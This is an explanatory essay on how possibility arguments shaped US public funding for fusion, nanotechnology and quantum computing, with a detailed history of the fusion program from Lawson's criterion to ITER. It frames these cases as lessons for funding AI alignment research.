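# How Speculative Technology Arguments Shaped Public Research Funding: Fusion, Nanotechnology, Quantum Computing and the Lessons for AI Alignment

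## What does it mean for a government to fund a technology that may not be possible?

Governments fund plenty of research whose outcome nobody can foresee. A smaller group of public programs aims at a specific technology that does not exist yet, because someone has argued that it could. Fusion power, nanotechnology and quantum computing all received US public money on this basis. In each case, scientists first made a possibility argument, reasoning that known physical or mathematical laws permit a technology that nobody could yet build. Legislation, agencies and budgets followed, sometimes decades later, and some of the money went to work quite unlike what the first advocates had in mind.

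The same problem has come up with artificial intelligence. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it uses systems that people can already buy. But some of it is meant for more capable systems that nobody has built, and funders must decide how much to spend on it before they can inspect those systems.

### Four claims that people run together

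A case for funding a speculative technology rests on four claims, and people arguing over a budget often slide from one to another.

- Possibility: known physical or mathematical law permits the technology.
- Feasibility: engineers can overcome the main obstacles in practice. An experiment or proof that shows how to overcome one of them is a feasibility demonstration.
- Affordability: someone can build it at a cost they are willing to bear.
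- Usefulness: once it exists, it will do something people want done, and do it better than the alternatives.

The nuclear chain reaction went from idea to working device in nine years. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, fled from Berlin to England in the spring of 1933. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he was crossing a London street that September when he realized that one nuclear reaction could set off others if some element released more than one neutron (an uncharged particle from the atomic nucleus) for each neutron it absorbed.

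A steady chain reaction needs k = 1, where k is the average number of neutrons from one reaction that go on to cause another. One starting reaction leads to kⁿ reactions in the nth generation. After 66 generations, the number of reactions per generation has fallen to about a thousandth of its starting value if k = 0.9, and grown more than 500-fold if k = 1.1.

In 1933 no known law ruled out a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction (a k of one or more), but Szilard had little other evidence that one was possible. The Nuclear Museum points out that nobody knew which element would work. Szilard suspected beryllium, but he was wrong, because knocking an extra neutron out of a beryllium nucleus uses up energy. His British patent application of 1934 describes a reactor with a heat exchanger and turbine, but he could not name the fuel. He offered the patent to the British government for free so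 that it would stay secret. The War Office declined in October 1935, and the Admiralty accepted the following February. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a history website, credits Szilard on the strength of this patent as the legally recognized inventor of the atomic bomb. Because the design lacked a known fuel, that credit seems generous, and an official in 1935 had decent reasons to ignore the patent.

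Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the missing part in December 1938, when they discovered that uranium nuclei split. They had not been looking for a chain reaction. Szilard borrowed money, persuaded Columbia University to give him a three-month guest appointment and set to work with Walter Zinn. By March 1939 they had found that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs. Enrico Fermi, working on another floor of the same building, and a team in France had found the same.

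That made the possibility argument solid, but it did not show that anyone could get k up to one, because some neutrons escape from the material and others end up in nuclei that do not split. Szilard and Fermi needed a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In July Szilard proposed graphite. He wanted perhaps 50 tons of it and 5 tons of uranium, at a cost of around $35,000. Columbia was reluctant, and the Army and the Navy refused. Szilard then enlisted Albert Einstein, whose letter warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. A government committee on uranium met on October 21, 1939, and limited support followed. On December 2, 1942, in Chicago, Fermi's team achieved the first sustained chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. Herbert Anderson, a member of the team, later credited Szilard with inventing the chain reaction eight years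 before Fermi built it.

Chicago Pile-1 showed that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible, but not whether it could produce affordable electricity. When Szilard heard of fission, he had expected nuclear power to cost too much. The usefulness of the research depended on the customer. A power company would have wanted cheap heat, but a government afraid of a German bomb had reason to fund the research whatever electricity might cost, and would have learned something valuable even if a chain reaction had proved impossible.

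This story offers little encouragement, because people retell it for its outcome, a working reactor. In 1934 nobody could have distinguished Szilard's idea from a clever guess that would fail, and his guess about beryllium did fail.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters which claim a piece of evidence supports. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent sure that a technology is possible. If it is possible, she gives it a 50 percent chance of being feasible; if feasible, a 40 percent chance of being affordable; and if affordable, a 50 percent chance of being useful. The chance that all four hold is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 9.5 percent. An advocate who keeps adding evidence that physics allows the technology could raise this only to 10 percent, even with a perfect proof, because the reviewer is already nearly sure of that claim. An experiment that showed the technology was feasible, and therefore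 possible, would raise it to 20 percent. Either figure might justify a program if the potential benefit is large or the research is likely to yield something else of value.

A funder of alignment research has to consider two questions. The first is whether anyone will manage to build AI systems far beyond today's, and at what cost. The second is whether a given method for keeping such systems aligned is possible, practical and cheap enough for developers to adopt. A funder who answers the first question correctly may still misjudge the method.

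### How US research money works

In the United States, one law usually endorses a technology and another pays for it. An authorization sets up a program and often caps its spending. An appropriation, which Congress normally passes every year, lets an agency spend. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that an authorization provides no money by itself. Congress may fund a program below the authorized level or not at all, even if the authorization calls for "not less than" some amount. Congress can also keep funding a program whose authorization has expired, because the two-step procedure comes from House and Senate rules that date from 1837 and 1850 and is not required by the Constitution.

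Congress can appropriate far less than it authorizes. The National Science Foundation funds a large share of the research at American universities. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, Congress had authorized $17.8 billion for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The president requested $3.9 billion. Congress cut the foundation's regular appropriation by $310 million from the previous year's $9.06 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). That left about $8.75 billion, roughly half of the authorized sum.

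Earlier years followed the same pattern as 2026. Since 2002 Congress has passed four laws authorizing growth for the foundation, yet its 2025 appropriation was only $195 million above that of 2003, after inflation. The most recent of these laws, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, also authorized growth at the Department of Energy's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* put the shortfall across the three agencies at over $8 billion. Appropriations are therefore a better guide than authorizations to what researchers received.

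Those appropriations go to agencies, because the US government has no central fund for research. Each agency draws up its own research budget, mostly to serve its own mission, and officials add up the national total afterwards. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the Department of Defense accounted for 62 percent of the research money in the president's 2026 request and the National Institutes of Health for 15 percent. A mission agency of this kind is a patron that pays for research because it has its own use for the result. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) describes how fusion research has had such a patron since 1951, first the Atomic Energy Commission and now the Department of Energy. A patron with a pressing need can support a technology that no company would fund, but it can also lose interest when its needs change, whatever the scientific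 merits.

A coordinating initiative is a much looser arrangement. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton launched in his budget for fiscal 2001, has no fund of its own. The participating agencies propose nanotechnology spending within their separate budgets, and Congress appropriates money to each agency. The initiative's budget is the sum of these amounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. In the first year it came to $464 million across eight agencies. The initiative's coordination office had $3.0 million in fiscal 2013, when the agencies' combined nanotechnology spending was about $1.55 billion. With a fifth of one percent of the money, the office can organize meetings and help prepare plans, but it cannot redirect the agencies' research toward a goal they do not share.

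### Relabeling and goal drift

Agencies had been funding nanoscale research for more than a decade before the initiative began, so its first-year total cannot all have gone to new work. Existing research can be relabeled, meaning that it is described in a new program's terms so that it counts toward the program or draws on its money. A chemist who has spent ten years on catalyst particles a few nanometers across might have a grant for catalysis one year and for nanotechnology the next. This need not be dishonest, since the particles really are that small and somebody has to decide what belongs in a budget that is a sum of other budgets. But a rise in the total does not show how much of the increase paid for research that would not otherwise have happened.

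Goal drift is a change in what a program works toward while its name or stated purpose stays much the same. Suppose Congress founds a program to build a reactor. Twenty years later, most of its researchers study the physics of hot gases, but the reactor still appears in the opening paragraph of every budget request. The money has paid for real and perhaps excellent research, but not for what the founders argued for. Drift may be a sensible response to bad news about feasibility. It may also come from a patron with other needs, or from scientists who prefer problems they already know how to work on. Spending figures will not show which of these happened. To find out, one needs to know who changed the goal and what they knew at the time.

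### Fusion, nanotechnology and quantum computing

Fusion power would use the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join, the process that heats the sun. Nanotechnology, as US agencies define it, is work on matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). The engineer Eric Drexler had argued for molecular manufacturing, a much more specific idea in which machines would build products by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. A quantum computer would calculate with quantum states to solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot practically solve.

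| Technology | First argument | First US public money | First law naming the goal | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Arthur Eddington, 1920, on the energy source of the stars | 1951, Atomic Energy Commission | Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, 1980, with a demonstration by 2000 | One machine has produced net fusion energy; no power plant |
| Nanotechnology | Richard Feynman, 1959, on controlling matter at the smallest scale | Agency research by about 1990; national initiative from fiscal 2001 | 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, 2003, for nanoscale research in general | Many products with nanoscale materials; no molecular manufacturing |
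| Quantum computing | Yuri Manin, 1980, and Feynman, 1981 | Mid-1990s, after Shor's code-breaking algorithm of 1994 | National Quantum Initiative Act, 2018 | Error correction works in experiments; industrial value unproven |

Dating the first argument for each technology involves some judgment. Writers often trace nanotechnology to Feynman's 1959 talk, for example, although he did not use the word in it.

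Of the three technologies, nanotechnology has ended up furthest from the most ambitious argument made for it. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service listed products such as faster processors, stain-resistant clothing and clear sunscreen, most of them incremental improvements on existing products. They are useful and affordable, but they provide almost no evidence on whether Drexler's machines are possible, which some chemists have disputed.

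A US government agency is now paying to test the later claims about quantum computing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, wants to know whether any design can reach "utility-scale operation" by 2033. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) defines this as a computer whose computational value exceeds its cost. Companies first describe a concept, for which DARPA pays up to $1 million, and then spend a year on a detailed research plan. Eleven had reached the planning stage by November 2025, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). In the third stage, independent experts test the hardware and the engineering. *IBM a step closer to building a fault-tolerant quantum computer* (Gibson, 2026) reported that IBM entered this stage in October 2026. The technology also looks more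 feasible than it did. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 percent on the company Quantinuum's Helios processor. This is good evidence about one large obstacle, but it doesn't show whether the finished machine would be worth more than it cost.

Stars show that fusion is possible. Its feasibility depends on energy gain, or Q, which is the fusion power a machine produces divided by the heating power that goes into the fuel. Only one machine has passed Q = 1, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which expects its own machine to be next. Q leaves out the electricity that runs the rest of the equipment, so a machine can pass Q = 1 and still be far from a power plant. Private investors are funding attempts to close that gap. In *Commonwealth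 Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, Proctor (2026) reported in July that the company had new money for its work toward a commercial plant. Another company, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). In 1980, Congress had chosen 2000 as the date for a demonstration of fusion power.

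## How did fusion power become a national program with a deadline?

The US first funded fusion power in 1951, four years before the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions a fusion reactor would have to meet. By 1980 physicists could calculate how far their best machines fell short of those conditions, and Congress had set a date for a power plant.

### What a reactor needs

Fusion started with an unusually strong argument that it was possible. Fusion powers the sun, and in November 1952 the United States released fusion energy on earth in its first test of a hydrogen bomb. Neither example helps much in designing a power plant. Gravity holds the sun's fuel together, which takes the mass of a star. A hydrogen bomb squeezes and heats its fuel with a fission explosion and destroys everything nearby.

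The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at high speed, so the fuel has to be very hot. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Each reaction makes a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy and can stay in the plasma and keep it hot. The neutron escapes with the rest, which a power plant would collect as heat.

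Lawson, who worked at Britain's atomic energy laboratory at Harwell, set out the energy accounts in a secret report in 1955. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, retrace his reasoning and extend it to a plasma that leaks heat. Three quantities matter:

- the density n, the number of nuclei per cubic meter;
- the temperature T, which physicists give in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius);
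- the energy confinement time τ, which is how long the plasma takes to lose as much heat as it contains.

A cubic meter of plasma contains 3nT of heat, so it loses 3nT/τ every second. The helium nuclei return n²RE/4, where E is the energy of one helium nucleus and R is a reaction rate that depends on temperature. The plasma keeps itself hot, a condition called ignition, if the second amount is at least as large as the first. Rearranging gives

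nτ ≥ 12T / (RE).

Multiplying both sides by T gives the form most fusion researchers now use, the triple product nTτ. Lawson worked with temperature and the product of density and time. Wurzel and Hsu, who include the energy the plasma radiates away, find that ignition requires a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV. Breakeven, where Q = 1, requires about a sixth as much.

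A machine might hold deuterium and tritium at 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees, with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter, which is about 250,000 times thinner than air. For the plasma to ignite, the confinement time must then be at least 2.9 × 10²¹ / (14 × 10²⁰), or about 2.1 seconds. Doubling the density would halve this time. Below 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees, the plasma cannot ignite at any density or confinement time, because it radiates more energy than the helium nuclei supply.

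Lawson's criterion gave physicists and their funders a way to measure progress. It could not show that a reactor was feasible, because Lawson did not address how to confine the plasma.

### Project Sherwood and two false alarms

The American fusion program began partly because of a false claim. In March 1951 Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, announced that the physicist Ronald Richter had produced controlled fusion in a laboratory on a lake island in Patagonia. Argentine scientists who inspected the laboratory the next year found nothing to support the claim, but the news had already led Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, to think about how to hold a plasma as hot as a star. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a magnetic field can keep them away from a wall. Spitzer proposed the stellarator, a closed tube with magnet coils wound around it, and within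 months the Atomic Energy Commission gave him $50,000 to study it.

The commission's secret fusion program, Project Sherwood, soon supported rivals to Spitzer's design. Los Alamos worked on the pinch, in which a strong electric current through the plasma produces a magnetic field that squeezes it. Livermore worked on the magnetic mirror, a tube whose magnetic field is stronger at the ends, which turns particles back. According to Rowberg, the program received $1 million for 1951 to 1953 and $10.7 million in fiscal 1957.

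Rowberg dates the end of secrecy in fusion research to 1957, while Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, dates it to a 1958 United Nations conference in Geneva. They may be referring to different steps. The public budget record begins in 1957 and Lawson published his analysis that year, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened up their research at Geneva. Dean attributes the decision to end secrecy to disappointment, because plasma had proved much harder to contain than scientists had hoped.

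In January 1958 British scientists at Harwell announced that ZETA, a large ring-shaped pinch machine, had probably achieved fusion at about 5 million degrees. They had detected neutrons, which fusion reactions should produce. That May they withdrew the claim. The neutrons were real, but they came from nuclei that instabilities in the plasma had accelerated into collisions. The plasma as a whole was not hot enough to fuse. Wurzel and Hsu point out that other early pinch experiments produced neutrons in the same way, and that this kind of fusion would not scale up to breakeven, so detecting real fusion could be poor evidence that a reactor would work.

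### The tokamak

Fusion budgets stagnated in the 1960s. Congress appropriated $33.1 million for fiscal 1960 and $29.3 million for fiscal 1970, a cut of more than a third after inflation. Early in the decade, it twice told the Atomic Energy Commission to save money by choosing among its five approaches to fusion. The commission refused, arguing that it was too early to choose. In hindsight it was right, because the approach that later took the lead was not one of the five.

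Soviet physicists had been working on the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnet coils and a current through the plasma together produce a twisted magnetic field. At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, they reported that their T-3 machine had reached temperatures and confinement times far beyond those of rival machines. Many Western physicists were doubtful because the Soviet team had inferred the temperature indirectly. A British team then took its own equipment to Moscow, shone a laser into T-3 and calculated the electron temperature from the scattered light. In 1969 the British team confirmed a temperature of about 10 million degrees. Princeton soon converted its largest stellarator, Model C, into a tokamak.

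This was much better evidence than ZETA's neutrons, because the British had no stake in a Soviet success and their method did not share the weaknesses of the original one.

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the figures for these machines and for two later American tokamaks, the Princeton Large Torus and Alcator A at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The last column compares each triple product with the 2.9 × 10²¹ that ignition requires.

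| Machine | Year | Temperature of nuclei (keV) | Confinement time (seconds) | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Times short of ignition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA | 1957 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million |
| Model C stellarator | 1969 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 29 million |
| T-3 tokamak | 1969 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 |
| Princeton Large Torus | 1976 | 1.54 | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 900 |
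| Alcator A | 1978 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 120 |

T-3's triple product was 200 times that of Model C, mostly because it held its heat 30 times as long. T-3 was still very far from a reactor, but it gave American officials a reason to think that a larger tokamak would do better.

### What the energy crisis changed

In 1971 the House Appropriations Committee complained that fusion research, which could solve the world's long-range energy problems, was moving too slowly. The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that year that, with enough money, it might show fusion to be scientifically feasible by 1980. Appropriations rose from $33.2 million for fiscal 1972 to $56.8 million for fiscal 1974, which began three months before the Arab oil embargo of October 1973.

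After the embargo, Congress increased fusion funding much faster, from $104.8 million for fiscal 1975 to $312.4 million for fiscal 1977. Adjusted for inflation, the 1977 budget was more than six times that of 1970. Rowberg makes clear that nobody in Congress expected fusion to relieve the oil shortage. Members wanted a long-term source of energy that no foreign government could cut off. The tokamak had already made fusion look more feasible when the embargo made it look more useful, and it is hard to say how much of the growth either would have produced alone.

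The new money paid for much larger machines. In 1974 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which then oversaw nuclear programs in Congress, urged the commission to prove scientific feasibility before building more expensive experiments. But proving feasibility seemed to require a more expensive experiment. A year later Congress authorized $215 million for one, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which was to burn deuterium and tritium and try to reach breakeven.

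### Five plans and five prices

The Energy Research and Development Administration took over fusion from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. A committee under Stephen Dean then drew up the agency's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Others would decide how much the country needed fusion and what it would pay, so the planners offered five schedules, which they called Logics.

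| Schedule | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost from fiscal 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research | Possibly never | No total given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

From Logic II to Logic IV, a faster program would cost less in total. A slower program has to pay its scientists and run its laboratories for more years, and in this plan those costs outweighed the savings from going slower. But the faster program needed more money per year at its peak, about $1.3 billion under Logic IV compared with less than $0.9 billion under Logic II. The planners also warned that a faster schedule could carry more risk, because engineers would have to design each machine before they had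 learned much from the previous one.

Logic III, the reference case, scheduled a demonstration plant for 1998, after three earlier machines. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor would start in 1981. A machine to test ignition or serve as a prototype for a power reactor would follow in 1985, then an experimental reactor that produced net electricity in the early 1990s. Officials would review the tokamak in 1979 and decide whether to go ahead with the second machine. If they chose to wait until 1983 for more results, the demonstration plant could slip to 2004. The 1998 date therefore assumed good results at each step, and the planners described their document as a management tool that would change with events.

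Congress wanted an earlier date. Officials told the Joint Committee in 1976 that the administration's budget would mean a demonstration reactor between 2005 and 2010. The committee called this slippage "unacceptable", directed the agency to aim for the late 1990s and authorized more money. But appropriations were too low for that goal. Logic III required $410 million in fiscal 1978, and Congress appropriated $325 million, much closer to the $303 million for Logic II.

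In 1979 the House Science and Technology Committee asked the Department of Energy, which had by then taken over the program, for two new cost estimates. A demonstration plant would cost $12.1 billion by 1995 or $11.9 billion by 2000, both in 1981 dollars and counting from 1981. The totals differed by less than 2 percent, but the earlier date would require more than $1 billion in some years, while annual spending for the later date would peak at $700 million. Rowberg thinks those high annual sums were probably the main reason officials had not taken the faster course.

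The estimated price of a plant around 2000 had also fallen by about a third since the 1976 plan, after adjustment for inflation and for the three years that had passed. The two estimates may not cover the same set of machines. Even so, the price was a rough guess, since it had changed that much in three years and most of the machines had not yet been designed.

### The act of 1980

Representative Mike McCormack of Washington wanted to develop fusion faster than the Department of Energy did. His first bill required a large engineering test facility by 1987, which the department opposed as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). The department convened a panel under Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories, which reported in June 1980 that the country was ready to explore whether fusion was feasible from an engineering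 standpoint. The panel preferred a more modest machine. A compromise with Senator Paul Tsongas's bill adopted that machine and moved the deadline to 1990, which the department considered reasonable.

The resulting law, the U.S. Congress' *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, set two main dates. The Secretary of Energy was to have a "fusion engineering device" operating by 1990. Congress defined this as a machine that achieves at least a burning plasma, in which fusion supplies much of the heat, and that engineers can use to test components. The second date, for a demonstration plant, was less precise. The act's opening lines call for the plant before the end of the twentieth century, while the formal goal is to operate it "at the turn of the twenty-first century". Carter (1980) gave the date as 2000 in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*.

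Congress defined the demonstration plant as large enough for engineers to extrapolate to commercial size, and added that it "need not be economically competitive" with other sources of energy. A plant could therefore have met the deadline without showing whether fusion could compete on cost.

The act's commitment to funding was even weaker. Congress found that an accelerated program would require funding to double within seven years, before inflation, with increases of 25 percent in both fiscal 1982 and fiscal 1983, but this finding did not commit anyone to provide the money. The act authorized money only for fiscal 1981 and left the amount to that year's separate authorization law. Dean describes the act as calling for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but the $20 billion does not appear in its text. Physics Today noted at the time that the outcome would depend largely on what the next Congress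 appropriated.

Congress also passed the act after inflation had cut the value of its fusion funding. The budget had grown in dollars since 1977, but by fiscal 1980 it bought about 11 percent less.

### Was money really the limit?

The boldest statement in the act is its seventh finding, that progress in magnetic fusion was "currently limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". Some good evidence supported it. Between T-3 in 1969 and Alcator A in 1978, the best triple product of any tokamak rose 1,200-fold, about tenfold every three years. At that rate, the remaining factor of 120 would have taken about six more years. In 1978 the Princeton Large Torus, which heated its plasma with beams of fast atoms, also reached about 60 million degrees, above the temperature at which ignition becomes possible in principle. Larger machines also cost more, so funding affected how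 soon anyone could build the next one.

But no single machine had achieved all of these results. Alcator A owed its record to a very dense plasma at only 0.8 keV, far too cold to ignite. The hot plasma at Princeton was much less dense. Nobody had yet run a tokamak on deuterium and tritium, and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor was still under construction. Extending the trend to ignition meant assuming that plasma would behave in the next machines as it had in smaller and mostly cooler ones. Planners at the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration had acknowledged this uncertainty in 1976, noting that theory predicted a significant change in how heat moves through the plasma once electrons passed 1 to 2 keV.

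The engineering was even less proven. The 1976 planners listed 21 major elements that a demonstration reactor would need, and only four were physics. The other 17 included superconducting magnets, tritium processing, plant maintenance and materials that could withstand the neutrons. For most of these, Logic III scheduled years of testing at increasing scale. Neutral beams, one of the ways to heat a plasma, delivered about 0.3 megawatts in experiments at the time, while a reactor might need around 100.

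The act's own fourth section told the Secretary of Energy to speed up work in areas "in which the lack of knowledge limits magnetic fusion energy systems", and it is hard to see how that differs from a technical barrier. The seventh finding is defensible if "currently" refers to the next step, since the Buchsbaum panel agreed that the country was ready to start on engineering. As support for a power plant in 2000, the finding went well beyond the evidence, because it assumed that money would solve problems nobody had yet run into.

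The finding was also difficult to refute. If the plant had failed despite full funding from Congress, the failure would have shown that technical barriers mattered more than the finding implied. If Congress provided less, a missed date alone would not show whether the cause was the budget, as fusion's supporters could claim, or the physics, as its critics could.

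## Why did the fusion deadline pass without a power plant?

Congress did provide less money. Ronald Reagan took office three months after Carter signed the act, and his administration held that the government should pay for long-term research and leave demonstration projects to companies. By 1983 it had cancelled or sharply cut most federal demonstrations of other energy sources, such as oil from shale. Robert Conn, a fusion engineer who had sat on the Buchsbaum panel, recalls in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (1999) that fusion survived because officials classed it as long-term research in an important field of science. The same policy counted against the power plant, because it was a demonstration project.

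### The law and the money

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compared the budget growth the act implied with the money the program received. Most of the figures here come from GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), and the 1988 appropriation comes from Rowberg.

| Fiscal year | Implied by the act ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Share |
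|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 394.1 (base year) | 394.1 | 100% |
| 1982 | 492.6 | 451.2 | 92% |
| 1983 | 615.8 | 466.1 | 76% |
| 1988 | 788.2 | 335.0 | 43% |

By the time of the audit, the Department of Energy had dropped both the engineering device due in 1990 and the demonstration plant. It now planned a single test reactor, intermediate between the two, whose design it would choose after 1988. It expected industry to build the plant after that, but industry representatives told the auditors that companies would not commit large sums until someone else had built a prototype showing that fusion could be profitable.

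The department had also halted construction of a facility in Richland, Washington, that would have bombarded material samples with neutrons as intense as those in a reactor. The department's research director told the auditors that this facility could have produced the necessary data in three to five years. The same work would take 500 to 2,000 years with the smaller neutron source that remained.

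Officials blamed the budget for all of this, but in 1984 the House Appropriations Committee was worried by their statement that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. In 1980, Congress had expected a demonstration plant in 20 years. The two figures are not quite comparable, because practical power would come some time after a demonstration, but the outlook had clearly worsened.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) formally gave up the deadline of 2000. Alvin Trivelpiece, who ran the department's energy research, wrote in the preface that there was less urgency than in the 1970s and that some problems had proved harder than expected. The planners added that "at this time it is not possible to design a fusion reactor". Their new goal was to establish the "scientific and technological base" for fusion. They wanted to work on components instead of one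 large machine, partly because a program funded by yearly appropriations can't easily protect a large machine from a year of low funding.

Appropriations had already begun to fall, from $470.8 million in fiscal 1984 to $335.0 million in fiscal 1988, a cut of 37 percent after inflation. The first major project to be lost was a magnetic mirror machine at Livermore, which had cost close to $400 million. The department closed it as soon as it was finished, without running an experiment, because the budget could not support both it and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. According to Conn, smaller mirror machines had also performed well below expectations, so money was only part of the reason. Princeton physicists then spent eight years designing a tokamak that could reach ignition or come close to it, but nobody funded it.

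### From energy program to science program

In 1990, a review committee recommended a program that, by Conn's account, would have required raising the annual budget from about $360 million to more than $700 million. The money did not come, so researchers cut most work that did not involve tokamaks. This let them keep the energy goal but left them open to criticism if anyone questioned whether the tokamak was the right machine.

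Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and set out to balance the budget. US fusion researchers were then asking for funding for a new tokamak that would cost about $1 billion and for the country's share of ITER, an international tokamak expected to cost roughly $10 billion. Members looking for savings saw both projects as commitments to years of spending.

For fiscal 1996 the department requested $366.1 million and Congress appropriated $244.1 million. Rowberg describes this as 40 percent below the request, but his own table shows 33 percent, and Conn, who chaired the department's fusion advisory committee at the time, also puts the loss at a third. Rowberg's 40 percent is closer to the cuts of 37 and 38 percent that the House and the Senate had first proposed.

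Congress told the department to reorganize the program around plasma science and alternatives to the tokamak, and to expect no growth. The department cancelled the billion-dollar tokamak, and the Princeton machine shut down in 1997. The Magnetic Fusion Energy program became Fusion Energy Sciences, and in 1998 Congress moved it from the department's energy supply account to its science account. Conn's committee summed up the new strategy as science with an energy goal. From 1990 to 1995 the department had a target of 2025 for commercial fusion, but by 2000 it had no target date.

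This goal drift happened openly. Congress ordered the change in writing, while its committees still named practical fusion energy as the ultimate aim. The change worked in that the budget stopped falling and rose to $250 million in fiscal 2000. Rowberg thought the arrangement was unstable because progress toward a reactor would eventually require large machines, and the program had lost its support by asking for them.

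### ITER

ITER began as a diplomatic project. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet plasma physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, promoted the idea of building a fusion experiment with the West. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed it at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, and design work with Europe and Japan followed.

In 1998 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to leave ITER. The partners had just put off a decision on construction for three years, partly because new theoretical work in the United States had raised doubts about how well the machine would perform. Members of Congress also questioned whether the tokamak was the most promising approach and whether the other partners would pay their share. Europe, Japan and Russia continued with a design that cost about half as much and aimed for Q = 10 instead of ignition. The United States rejoined in 2003, and in 2006 seven members signed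 a treaty to build ITER in southern France. Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and each of the others pays about 9 percent.

The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives the main target as 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. Helium nuclei would carry 100 megawatts of the fusion power, so the plasma would supply two-thirds of its own heat. If fusion power only equaled the heating power (Q = 1), the plasma would supply a sixth. No tokamak has run with a plasma that mostly heats itself, and studying such a plasma is the best scientific reason to build ITER. ITER will have no turbine and will not generate electricity.

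ITER's dates have slipped repeatedly. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the first plasma was due in 2016, then 2019, then 2020, and in 2016 the target became 2025. The present schedule has research starting in 2034 and the use of deuterium and tritium in 2039. Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general, has argued that describing the latest delay as nine years overstates it. The 2025 plasma, he said, would have been a brief, weak test in an incomplete machine, and the deuterium-tritium work has moved by only four years, from 2035. This is a fair point about the latest revision, but it doesn't apply to the earlier ones. He attributed the delay to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, faults that needed repair, and overly optimistic planning.

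Nobody can give an exact price for ITER, because its members supply most of the machine as finished parts and each does its own accounting. In 2010 the estimate was around €15 billion. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 European auditors put Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before.

Assembly has gone better recently. Builders installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July. They lowered the seventh into place on November 25 and 26, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

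### The National Ignition Facility

The only machine to have passed breakeven, the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, was built for the nuclear weapons program. It fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about a centimeter long. The X-rays this produces blast away the surface of a fuel capsule the size of a peppercorn, and the rest of the capsule implodes. Lawson's reasoning still applies, but the fuel stays together for less than a billionth of a second, so it has to be extremely dense.

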